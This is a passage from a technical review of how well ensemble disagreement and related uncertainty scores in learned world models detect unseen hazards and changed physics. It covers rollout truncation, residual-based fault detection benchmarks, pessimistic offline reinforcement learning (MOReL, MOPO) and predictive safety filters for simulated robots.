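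Vakalis tried to correct the disagreement score by adding a measure of distance from the training data. This raised the rank correlation by 0.024 for the predictors used to develop the formula, but the same formula lowered it from 0.776 to 0.756 for a second family of models and from 0.417 to 0.388 for a third.

### Scoring the transition, not the destination

If a rollout leaves the training data and then returns to familiar states, the best chance to detect the problem is at the transition where it leaves. This is a reason to score the latent state and action together, as Seo and colleagues do. In their car tests, adding the action to the density score greatly improved detection.

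The planner must then keep track of the highest score in the rollout. Suppose one transition in a 20-step rollout scores 2.0 and the other 19 score 0.5. The average is 0.575, so a threshold of 1.0 on the average would not flag the rollout, but the same threshold on the maximum would. The value function of Seo and colleagues has a similar effect because it keeps the worst safety margin in the rollout. This may be why their filter worked well in the two-strip task despite relying on the kind of model that Berger and colleagues criticise.

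Keeping the maximum does not help if no single transition scores high. In the rollouts from familiar states, error built up gradually while disagreement stayed low.

### Cutting rollouts short

Another remedy is to end an imagined rollout when uncertainty becomes too high. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues do this in MACURA, an algorithm that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts starting from real states. The threshold is the 95th percentile of disagreement after the first imagined step, averaged over training so far and multiplied by a factor the engineer chooses.

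MACURA also limits every rollout to ten steps, because small errors can add up even if each one is below the threshold. The paper bounds the gap between imagined and real returns by a sum that counts each step's error again at every later step. With little discounting and the same error at each step, the bound is about 55 times the one-step term for a ten-step rollout and about 5,050 times for a 100-step rollout.

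MACURA learned faster than earlier methods of its type on most tasks with standard simulated robots. Setting its uncertainty threshold too high let the policy exploit errors in the model. Setting it too low also made learning unstable, probably because the remaining rollouts were too alike.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed limit with a budget for accumulated uncertainty. Their method, Infoprop, treats the ensemble members' predictions as noisy measurements of the same true next state. If $\sigma^2$ is the predicted noise variance and $V$ the variance of the members' means, the variance that remains after seeing one sample from the model is

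$$\tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2V}{\sigma^2+V}.$$

In the earlier example with three members and a noise variance of 0.04, this value is 0.0057 at the familiar state and 0.038 at the unseen state where the members differ. At the unseen state where they agree on a wrong prediction, it is only 0.00027, so Infoprop would miss that error too.

Infoprop converts the remaining variance into entropy, measured in bits, and stops a rollout in either of two cases:

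1. One step loses more information than 99% of the model's predictions on real data.
2. The total loss exceeds 100 times the loss of a very precise prediction, defined as the 1st percentile on real data.

A budget of 1 bit lasts 100 steps if each prediction is very precise and loses 0.01 bits, but only ten steps if each loses 0.1 bits.

On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real data, while an earlier method's 11-step rollouts were widely scattered. Learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, and the paper attributes this instability mainly to how the policy learned from the longer rollouts.

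These experiments measure learning and do not test whether the signal detects hazards left out of the data. Eisele and colleagues come closer to a safety test, since their filter uses Infoprop's measure and counts excessive uncertainty as a failure. On a cart-and-pole task and a walking robot, the filter reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. Counting the cut-off as a failure matters because a rollout that just ended would not penalise the policy for heading towards unfamiliar states.

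Stopping rules based on disagreement may not work in a latent model with an attractor. In the one-dimensional example, the disagreement scores start at 1 and shrink by a fifth at each step, so their sum never exceeds 5. A rollout with a limit of 6 on this sum could continue forever, even as its error approached 1. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that latent models behave fundamentally differently and leave adapting these methods to future work.

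Zymla and colleagues use a similar cut-off, but to train the model itself with less computation. Compared with fixed 32-step rollouts, their method used 72% less rollout computation and reduced the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. Fixed eight-step rollouts gave the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160. A model trained only on short rollouts may therefore be a poor choice for a planner that needs warning many steps ahead.

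### Observing again

Berger and colleagues' posterior-informed rollouts show how much new images help. A planner can use new images by executing one action, updating the latent state from the camera and planning again, so that old errors do not carry over into the new plan.

However, the images arrive only as the system moves, so each new plan still has to extend far enough ahead without later images. Suppose the car's predictions are reliable for ten steps, which cover 50 centimetres, but the car needs 80 centimetres to turn. The strip then comes within range too late for the car to avoid it, even if the state is updated at every step. The reliable horizon has to be longer than the time the system needs to avoid the hazard.

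### A check by horizon and within each step

An engineer can measure that horizon with recorded trajectories that played no part in training:

1. Choose a horizon longer than the time needed to avoid the hazard, such as 20 steps for the car. Group the starting states by their true position, not by their uncertainty.
2. Run the model from each start with the recorded actions and no new observations. At every step, save the disagreement and the error in physical units.
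3. Plot the median disagreement and the median error against the step number, separately for familiar starts and for those that lead into the held-out hazard.
4. At each step number, compute the rank correlation between disagreement and error across trajectories.
5. At each step number, take the highest disagreement so far in every rollout and compute the AUROC for separating rollouts that have entered the hazard from those that have not.
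6. In a simulator, repeat the test with the kinds of actions that the planner tries, since recorded actions may stay closer to the training data.

The fourth step must calculate the correlation separately for each rollout step. Suppose three rollouts have disagreements of 1, 2 and 3 at the first rollout step and errors of 3, 2 and 1. At the tenth, they have disagreements of 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 13, 12 and 11. The rank correlation between disagreement and error is −1 at each of these steps, but pooling all six points gives +0.54.

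The estimated correlation is also less precise with fewer trajectories. If there is no real relationship, its standard error is about 0.10 with 100 independent trajectories and 0.05 with 400, so a value below about 0.2 from 100 trajectories could easily be due to chance.

| Disagreement over the rollout | Error over the rollout | Correlation within each step | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stays clearly positive | Use disagreement up to the last step where this holds |
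| Rises | Rises | Falls towards zero | Limit the horizon by measured error, because disagreement mostly reflects the step number |
| Falls or stays flat | Rises | Any value | Keep the highest score from the early transitions, and do not treat later low scores as reassurance |
| High from the start | Stays low | Any value | Expect false alarms, because the model extrapolates well there |

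## Familiar states in which the physics has changed

Disagreement can also miss an error at the first predicted step, in a state that the training data cover well. If a floor becomes slippery, or a box is heavier than those in the training data, the camera image and the robot's command may look the same as before. Every member then predicts what it learned for those inputs, so the members agree but are wrong. The worn steering described earlier is an example of such a concept shift. Every member predicts a turn of 3.6 degrees in one step, but the car turns only 1.8 degrees.

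A change in the physics can still affect disagreement indirectly. It may carry the system into states it never visited in training. If the model receives several past observations, as the one Khan and Šiljak tested does, the change may also make the recent motion look unusual.

### A slippery floor in a block-pushing task

The world model DINO-WM works on the simulated block-pushing task Push-T. A fixed image network turns each camera frame into features. A predictor estimates the features of the next frame from the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions. The predictor receives no direct measurement of the block, so it can get the block's position and motion only from the images.

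Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors on resampled data and used the spread of their predictions as the disagreement score. To measure error in physical units, they trained a separate readout that converts features into a block position, and compared that position with the true one in the simulator. Errors are in pixels of the simulator's frame, in which the block is 120 pixels wide.

In a rollout imagined from a single frame, a later change in the floor never enters the model's inputs, so disagreement is the same whether or not the floor changes. The researchers therefore gave the predictors three real frames at every step and had them predict only the next one. For each kind of change, they ran 200 matched pairs of rollouts, one with the change and one without. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run.

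| Change during the run | Physical error | Prediction residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove of the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

With a threshold that flagged 5% of the unchanged rollouts, disagreement flagged only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor. It could not have risen at the shove, because the input frames did not yet show the displaced block. Two steps later they did, but disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal value. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised it to 1.13 times normal.

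Disagreement fell on the slippery floor, even though it normally rises with the block's motion and the sliding block moved nearly twice as far. The fall was even clearer among steps with similar displacement. One possible reason is that, in a single frame, a block sliding free of the pusher looks like a block at rest, which is easy to predict.

Under the familiar physics, the same score was useful one step ahead, where it had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. In imagined rollouts, the correlation dropped to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50. Disagreement responded weakly even to unfamiliar actions, even though the model receives actions as inputs. By the tenth imagined step, these actions had multiplied physical error by 2.6 but disagreement by only 1.2.

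### Why the predictors missed the change

Either the image features contain no evidence of the slippery floor, or they contain some that the predictors do not use. Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on the features of the same three frames, and it distinguished slippery runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77. The features therefore contain some evidence, although the classifier may have relied partly on where the block ended up rather than how it moved. The AUROC for the change in friction was only 0.60, so the image network had probably discarded much of the evidence of that change.

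They then changed the predictors' input frames. In one version, they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes every sign of motion. On the slippery floor the block typically moves 46 pixels over the three frames, so a predictor that used this motion should become much less accurate without it, but the error changed by less than 3%. In another version, they took the two earlier frames from a different run, which raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore use the content of the earlier frames but make little use of the block's motion between frames.

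A predictor can fit the training data well without learning to measure the speed of a free block. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Friction also never varies in the data.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem. If no member uses the block's motion, a change that shows up only in that motion cannot make the members' predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak did not test this with randomised priors or different image networks, but the argument applies to any ensemble in which no member uses the evidence of the change.

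The ensemble is the weakest part of the study. It has only three members, each trained for about 5% of the optimisation steps used for the publicly released model, and their one-step error was more than twice that model's. Better-trained members might produce different alarm rates. The finding that the predictor ignores motion is firmer, because it also held for the released model. The readout is imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels on real frames, compared with a typical prediction error of 7.9 pixels. Correcting for the readout's bias made the increase on the slippery floor larger, at 3.04 times. All the results come from one simulated task, and a model that trains its encoder together with its dynamics might behave differently.

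### Comparing the prediction with the outcome

The prediction residual rose in all three cases in the table. After the shove, a threshold on the residual flagged 85% of rollouts, while a threshold on disagreement flagged 6% at the same false-alarm rate. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models (2023)* uses a similar score for reinforcement-learning agents, the mismatch between the states a world model predicts and those the agent observes.

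For the car with worn steering, the heading residual is 1.8 degrees at the first full turn. If the model's heading errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees, one such residual is weak evidence of a fault, but several in the same direction are strong evidence and would soon push a cumulative sum over its threshold. The fault doesn't affect the residual while the car drives straight, so it can't be detected then.

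The car can compute a residual only after it observes the outcome. This delay matters little when the steering is worn and the road is open, because a few harmless turns can reveal the fault. But if the floor is icy only inside the hazardous strip, the car is already in the strip when it detects the first unusual residual. A planner also cannot use the residual to compare imagined plans, because those plans have no outcomes yet.

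A large residual alone does not show whether a sensor is faulty or the physics has changed. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) treats high surprise under the world model as a sign of a faulty sensor. The system then rejects the observation and relies more on the model. This is sensible when glare blinds a camera, and the paper's tests involve corrupted observations of this kind. On a slippery floor it would be wrong, because the rejected observation is the evidence that the model no longer applies.

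Comparing a high residual with the disagreement recorded before the step narrows down the possible causes. If both are high, the system has probably entered a region that the model predicts badly. If only the residual is high, the physics may have changed, a sensor may have failed, or the members may share an error.

### Benchmarks that change the environment

Most tests of residual-based detection begin with an ordinary run and introduce a fault partway through. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built such a benchmark from seven simulated control tasks. It includes four sensor faults and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. The benchmark excludes faults that made the controller fall or crash almost at once, because those are trivial to detect.

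The detector is an ensemble of recurrent networks that predict future observations from past ones. The anomaly score is the average distance between the predictions and the actual observations. Predicting further ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, which has only a tiny effect on a single step. But it can also delay the warning, since a prediction 20 steps ahead can be checked only 20 steps later.

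In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues added the action to the model's inputs. Their detector, PEDM, is an ensemble of five probabilistic networks. It samples 200 possible next states from each network and scores the transition by the smallest squared distance between a sample and the observed next state, so one accurate sample is enough for the transition to count as normal. The researchers tested PEDM by multiplying the robot's mass, altering its actions or pushing on its body.

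They also compared this score with the variance of the sampled predictions from the same ensemble. The table shows the AUROC for severe changes.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Distance to the observed state | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

This supports the findings of Khan and Šiljak with models that receive physical states instead of images. The comparison does not test disagreement alone, because the variance of the samples also includes predicted noise. Haider and colleagues suggest that the members often make similar, overconfident errors in anomalous states. In a familiar state with changed physics, though, the members' accuracy about the old physics is enough to explain their agreement. When the researchers changed the settings by only about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was close to 0.5, but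 the controller's performance hardly changed.

Residuals can miss faults that are visible only over several steps, such as the time-correlated noise that Nasvytis and colleagues used. This noise is no larger than the random noise in the training runs, so each value looks ordinary, and PEDM did little better than chance on most of these tests. Their own detector, DEXTER, has no dynamics model. It computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps of each state component, and a set of random decision trees scores how unusual they are. DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89 on a signal made up only of noise. PEDM did better on severe changes to CartPole's physics, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER.

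*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduced the statistics to two: the average over the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. It trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and twenty for DEXTER. It scored higher than PEDM in 11 of 12 settings with correlated noise in the observations, but lower in four of five with severe changes to a robot arm's physics or actions.

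### What the newest comparison measures

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to predict the next state and another to recover the previous state from the next one. Their method, ACTI, starts from the difference between the two log-likelihoods,

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

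It then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its usual value at that time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Across six simulated tasks, ACTI had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

The backward model did not measurably improve detection. A control with only the forward model had a similar AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using the forward model alone. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the AUROC by 0.040. Giving the models the action as an input raised it by 0.010.

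Three of the four faults in the main comparison corrupt the recorded observations, and only the stuck actuator affects the system itself. The high average is therefore mostly evidence about sensor faults. Even plain ensemble disagreement reached 0.864, which is expected when corrupted readings make the inputs unfamiliar.

A separate test multiplied every change in the state by a constant, as if the system had become more responsive. It gave these AUROC values:

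| Score | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.843 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 |
| Distance of the state from the training data | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.835 |

Disagreement detected the changed physics only in Breakout, where the state's distance from the training data worked equally well. The altered dynamics had apparently made the observations there unfamiliar. In the other two tasks, the states still looked familiar, and disagreement did little better than chance.

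Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring these tests. Earlier studies compare a detector's scores after the fault with its scores before it, but these scores can drift even during a normal run. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect a fault. The AUROC values in the earlier studies may therefore be somewhat inflated. Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each faulty run with a matching fault-free run at the same time step.

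### Why these results do not carry over to unseen regions

None of these benchmarks leaves a dangerous region out of the training data.

| Benchmark | Changes to the physics or the actions | Changes to the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Wind, gravity, the agent's components | Noise, drift, dead or miscalibrated sensors |
| Haider and colleagues | Mass, outside force, altered actions | None |
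| Nasvytis and colleagues, also used by Aljaafari and colleagues | Correlated noise added to the state | Correlated noise added to the readings |
| Mittag and colleagues, main comparison | Stuck actuator | Noise, missing values, shifted readings |
| Khan and Šiljak | Slippery floor, friction, shove, sluggish arm | Lighting |

Suppose a residual detector finds every change in the car's steering, and the car then enters the unseen strip. If the model correctly extends the motion rule to the strip, the residual is zero and the detector gives no warning, although the car is in danger. If the model is wrong there, the residual appears only once the car is inside. Conversely, the filter of Seo and colleagues, which worked well for the strips, could still miss worn steering.

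Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also separate states that an agent rarely met in training from environments whose transition rule has changed. They argue that detectors built for one miss the other. Their detector learns which transitions are likely and flags those it reconstructs badly, which is meant to cover both cases. It still needs the observed next state, so it cannot warn before the step.

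### Inferring the physics from recent history

A model could instead estimate the current physics and use the estimate in its predictions. Khan and Šiljak point to two methods. Rapid motor adaptation (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) summarises friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of a legged robot's states and actions. A method from Rakelly and colleagues (2019) keeps a probability distribution over a hidden task variable and updates it from recent experience.

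For the car, the hidden variable could be the steering strength $c$, which is 1 when the car is new:

$$\theta' = \theta + 0.05\,c\,a .$$

With the heading noise of 0.9 degrees assumed above, ten full-turn steps, or half a second of turning, determine $c$ with a standard error of about 0.08, which is enough to distinguish a strength of 0.5 from 1. Unlike a residual alarm, the estimate also improves later plans. At half strength the tightest turn has a radius of 1.6 metres instead of 0.8, so a car heading straight for the upper strip must start turning before $p_y=-1.0$ instead of $-0.2$.

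The estimate could make disagreement useful again. If the training data contain steering strengths from 0.8 to 1.2, an estimate of 0.5 is an unfamiliar input, so the members' predictions are more likely to differ. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a world model built on fixed image features, and Khan and Šiljak name it as the next experiment.

Learning to use the history would require training data in which the physics varies. If every drive has $c=1$, a network can fit the data without using the history, just as the block-pushing predictors did. Training with several levels of friction would probably fix the slippery floor, but Khan and Šiljak warn that nothing in this training pushes a predictor to represent whatever else stayed constant. A model that has learned only about friction might attribute a heavier block's slow response to a rougher floor. It would then predict the next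 push well but mispredict how the block behaves when the robot lifts it.

They suggest first checking whether the model's inputs reveal the quantity of interest at all. The frame-replacement test then checks whether the model uses that information. A model that passes both checks is still subject to the delay, because its history has to include some experience of the new physics. A car that first meets ice at the edge of the strip has no such history when it must decide whether to turn.

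## Acting on a flag, and whether uncertain means dangerous

Once a detector flags a transition, the system needs a response. In offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from recorded data, researchers mostly either make the unfamiliar transition lead to a dead end with a large penalty or subtract a multiple of its uncertainty from the reward. Both responses discourage the policy from going where the model is uncertain, which helps with safety only if the uncertain places include the dangerous ones.

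### A dead end or a toll

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, uses the dead end. It counts a state-action pair as known only if the learned distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Every unknown pair leads to the absorbing state HALT, where the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step.

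The definition is strict. Suppose one coordinate of the car's next position has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the model has learned that noise exactly. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pair is known only if the predicted mean is within a quarter of a millimetre of the true mean.

*MOPO* (2020) keeps the unfamiliar transition but makes it less attractive. The policy trains on the reward

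$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty.

Suppose a route through the strip saves the car ten steps, each worth 1 point, and that four transitions on it each have an uncertainty of 1. With $\lambda = 2$, MOPO's penalty is 8 points, so its planner drives through the strip. With $\lambda = 3$, the penalty is 12 points, so the planner goes around. MOReL's planner would go around in both cases if the detector labelled even one of the four transitions unknown and the penalty for HALT were large enough. However, MOReL does not penalize a transition whose uncertainty is just below its threshold, while MOPO does.

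The penalty for HALT also has to be in proportion to the penalty for real accidents. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 5 points and ends the run, while HALT carries a penalty of 1 point per step, which adds up to 20 points with a discount factor of 0.95. A planner with only these two options would then choose a certain crash over a transition it cannot predict.

### What the lower bound requires

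Kidambi and colleagues prove that the pessimistic model does not flatter any policy by much. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the real system and $J_p(\pi)$ its value in the pessimistic model. If the model has the right starting states, all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and HALT costs $R$ per step, then

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J_p(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

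This holds for every policy, including one that a planner picked for its high predicted value, so it would rule out the exploitation described earlier, where a planner favors policies the model is wrong about.

The proof goes through an intermediate system that follows the true dynamics at known pairs and moves to HALT at unknown ones.

1. Compare the learned model with the intermediate system. At each known pair, one can make them take the same step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The chance that they have separated by step $t$ is then at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, and each step after that changes the reward by at most $2R$. Adding up these differences with discounting gives the correction term.
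2. Compare the intermediate system with the real one. They behave identically until the policy reaches an unknown pair. From then on the intermediate system pays the lowest possible reward, so it can't be worth more than the real one.

The correction is small only if $\alpha$ is tiny. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, values lie between −20 and 20. The correction is then 7.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.76 for $\alpha = 0.001$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 198, close to the maximum possible difference between two values, which is 200.

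The first step of the proof requires the model to be accurate at every pair that the detector classifies as known. Ensemble disagreement doesn't guarantee this accuracy. In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues classify pairs by comparing the maximum pairwise distance between four networks' predictions with a threshold that they tune.

In the earlier example, all three ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction at the unseen state, so any threshold that accepts the familiar state also labels the unseen one as known. The predicted and true distributions there hardly overlap, so their total variation distance is close to 1. Because the theorem uses a single $\alpha$ for all known pairs, its correction rises to about 760 at $\gamma = 0.95$, in a problem where values differ by at most 40. The policy may seldom reach that state and so suffer little harm, but the theorem no longer guarantees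 that the harm is small.

MOPO's theorem has the same gap. It guarantees that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small, if $u$ is an "admissible" error estimator, meaning it never falls below the model's true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that in practice ensemble-based heuristics replace this upper bound.

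According to the same paper, MOPO's developers tried only one heuristic, the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts, which is not a measure of disagreement. Others introduced alternatives later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, describes the penalty in methods of this type as typically based on disagreement. Anyone who reads that a system uses "a MOPO penalty" should check which score it uses, since the largest predicted noise was among the weaker scores in Seo and colleagues' car test.

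### What pessimism gains and costs

MOReL worked well in practice despite the missing guarantee. Kidambi and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots with five datasets each, and it had the best average reward in 12 of the 20 cases. Throughout training, the policies' value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded their value in the simulator. Without pessimism, policies often did well at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests that they were exploiting the model.

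These experiments used datasets of a million steps and measured reward. They show that disagreement can keep a policy close to well-modelled behaviour, but none of them tested a hazard withheld from the training data.

The other half of the theorem puts a limit on the cost. The pessimistic model can undervalue a policy by up to a further

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real system. If a policy reaches a harmless unknown pair at step 20, with $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this comes to 14.3 points out of a range of 40. The planner would probably reject the route although nothing on it is dangerous. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every offline method suffers a loss of nearly this size when the best policy leaves the data. Better algorithms can't remove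 it, because the recordings simply don't contain the answer.

Penalising uncertain predictions, as MOPO does, can be more restrictive in practice than ending the rollout when uncertainty is too high, as MOReL does. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. Results from Kidambi and colleagues partly support this. On data that included expert behaviour, with the expert's score set to 100, MOPO scored 24 for a hopping robot and 45 for a walking one, while MOReL scored 109 and 96. On a running robot, MOPO did better, with 63 against 53. The penalty is not always too restrictive, though, since *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar one to train policies for real robots.

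Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult for the same reason as choosing a threshold. The engineer can measure how much a higher $\lambda$ reduces reward on familiar tasks, but can't measure how much it improves safety without examples of the hazard.

### Filters that keep to what the model knows

While penalties shape a policy during training, a safety filter checks every action as the system runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called UPSi. When the policy proposes an action, UPSi searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. Every predicted outcome must respect the safety constraints, every step must stay where the ensemble's uncertainty is low, and the sequence must end in a set of states where the system can remain safe.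 The system takes the first action in the sequence and then repeats the search.

UPSi measures certainty as the share of the predictive variance that is noise. For one state component with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a variance $V$ between the members' means, this is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+V}.$$

Frauenknecht and colleagues require the average over all components to be at least 0.7 for a cart that balances a pole and 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone. In the example with three members, $G$ is 0.86 at the familiar state, 0.04 at the unseen state where the members differ, and 0.99 at the unseen state where they agree on the wrong answer. UPSi would therefore rate that wrong prediction as the most reliable of the three.

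Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the set of outcomes UPSi predicts contains every state the system can reach. The proof assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the ensemble is certain, that it does not underestimate the noise, and that the dynamics change smoothly. The first assumption serves the same purpose as the guarantee in MOReL's definition, which is also assumed to hold for the ensemble. To check the result, they simulated the cart and pole 100,000 times, and every run stayed inside the predicted set. They had trained that model on plentiful data and evaluated it only where it was certain.

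The version of UPSi they ran on the three tasks leaves out several parts of the theory, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. It still led to fewer constraint violations during training than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty requirement, and the policies earned about as much reward. On the cart and pole, UPSi failed to find an acceptable plan in 0.75% of training steps, compared with 7.15% for XMPSC.

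When UPSi finds no plan, it continues with the last good one. If that runs out, it uses the policy's action unfiltered, which is a weak response to a situation the filter could not certify.

UPSi also intervenes often, changing up to 52% of the pendulum's actions, 96% of the cart's and 100% of the drone's in evaluation. Many of these changes may be tiny, because the filter picks the nearest acceptable action, so frequent changes don't necessarily mean a large loss of performance. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because each search for the drone took between 10 and 26 seconds, far too long to control it in flight.

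Eisele and colleagues avoid the search by training their filter, Dyna-SAuR, in advance. It learns from imagined rollouts to avoid both failures and excessive uncertainty. In each state, it divides the possible actions into a permitted and a forbidden part. When the action is a single number between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number $h$ in the same range. The sign of $h$ gives the permitted direction, and the boundary lies at $2|h|-1$ in that direction. With $h = 0.75$, only actions of at least 0.5 are allowed, so a proposed −0.2 becomes 0.5. With $h = 0.1$, anything above −0.8 passes unchanged. Training favours small values of $|h|$ so that the filter doesn't restrict actions more than it needs to.

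On the cart-and-pole task, Dyna-SAuR caused at most one failure in each training run. This count excludes any failures during the collection of an initial dataset, which Eisele and colleagues gathered without safety constraints. That dataset had 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for a walking robot. They also gave the filter an exact definition of failure, such as the largest allowed angle of the pole, so it only had to learn which actions lead to failure.

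They directly tested the assumption that certainty implies accuracy, which is their most useful result for anyone building a detector. They took two slices through the cart's four-dimensional state space, with 6,561 states in each, and compared predicted and true outcomes for 32 actions per state. Every state-action pair that the ensemble classified as certain had an error below 0.01 in all five successive models they examined. The filter was conservative, since the accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one.

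This is good evidence that disagreement can serve the same purpose as MOReL's guarantee in a small, smooth system. However, it comes from one training run, and the physics was the same everywhere. The check also needs a simulator that gives the true outcome in places the data do not cover. Someone with a real robot and an unseen hazard has no such simulator, or has one that may be wrong there.

### A test in which avoiding uncertainty led to more collisions

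A detector that finds every wrong prediction could still miss most of the danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) measured how well uncertainty tracks danger in a simulated arena 10 metres square, with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. A robot has to reach a goal using a 32-beam lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its planner compares 50 sequences of ten actions and chooses the one with the lowest cost, which is the remaining distance to the goal, plus a small penalty for effort, plus $\lambda$ times a risk score.

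Wang kept the model and planner the same, changed only the risk score, and did 200 runs for each setting. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The AUROC measures how well each risk score separates collisions from other states.

| Risk score | AUROC | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.60 | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 0.97 | 26% | 16% | 14% |
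| Predicted time to collision | Not given | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Closeness to the nearest obstacle | 1.00 | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement was the only change that did not help. Across about 50,000 states, disagreement correlated at 0.108 with closeness to obstacles. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang explains that an obstacle the robot has already observed is easy to predict, whereas small errors grow in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids uncertainty therefore moves out of some open areas and into narrow, predictable corridors, where collisions are more likely.

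Disagreement was almost unrelated to danger here. Wang describes it as anti-correlated with safety, but the overall correlation is weakly positive. The rise from 26% to 34% is also less certain than the comparison with the other scores. If the two sets of 200 runs were independent, a gap of at least 8 points would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting conditions for each setting, which could make the evidence stronger, but reports no test for this comparison. The difference between disagreement and the collision predictor at $\lambda = 5$ is clearly significant ($p < 10^{-4}$).

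Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The 26% baseline collision rate matches none of the four models in the main comparison, whose rates are 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. The training set has about 57,000 transitions from 200 episodes, but an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so there could be at most 40,000 transitions unless the limit was longer during data collection.

The planner's cost function explains part of the result, because it penalizes collisions only through the risk score. Disagreement alone therefore had to represent the obstacles. The filters of Seo, Eisele and Frauenknecht and their colleagues all combine a definition or classifier of failure with a limit on uncertainty. Wang did not test that combination, so the experiment is evidence against replacing a collision penalty with uncertainty, but provides little evidence about using the two together.

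### Known obstacles are not unseen hazards

Obstacles were part of the environment throughout Wang's experiment, so it did not leave out a hazard. An ensemble that has learned about obstacles well should be certain near them, as in the earlier case of the car that drives at an obstacle in its training data.

The collision predictor's training data must also have contained collisions, since it consisted of about 50,000 state-action pairs, each labeled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The dynamics models' data probably did too, though Wang does not state this outright. Every episode ends when the robot hits something, and even the best planner hit something in 12% of runs, so 200 episodes without a collision would be surprising unless someone had removed the collisions.

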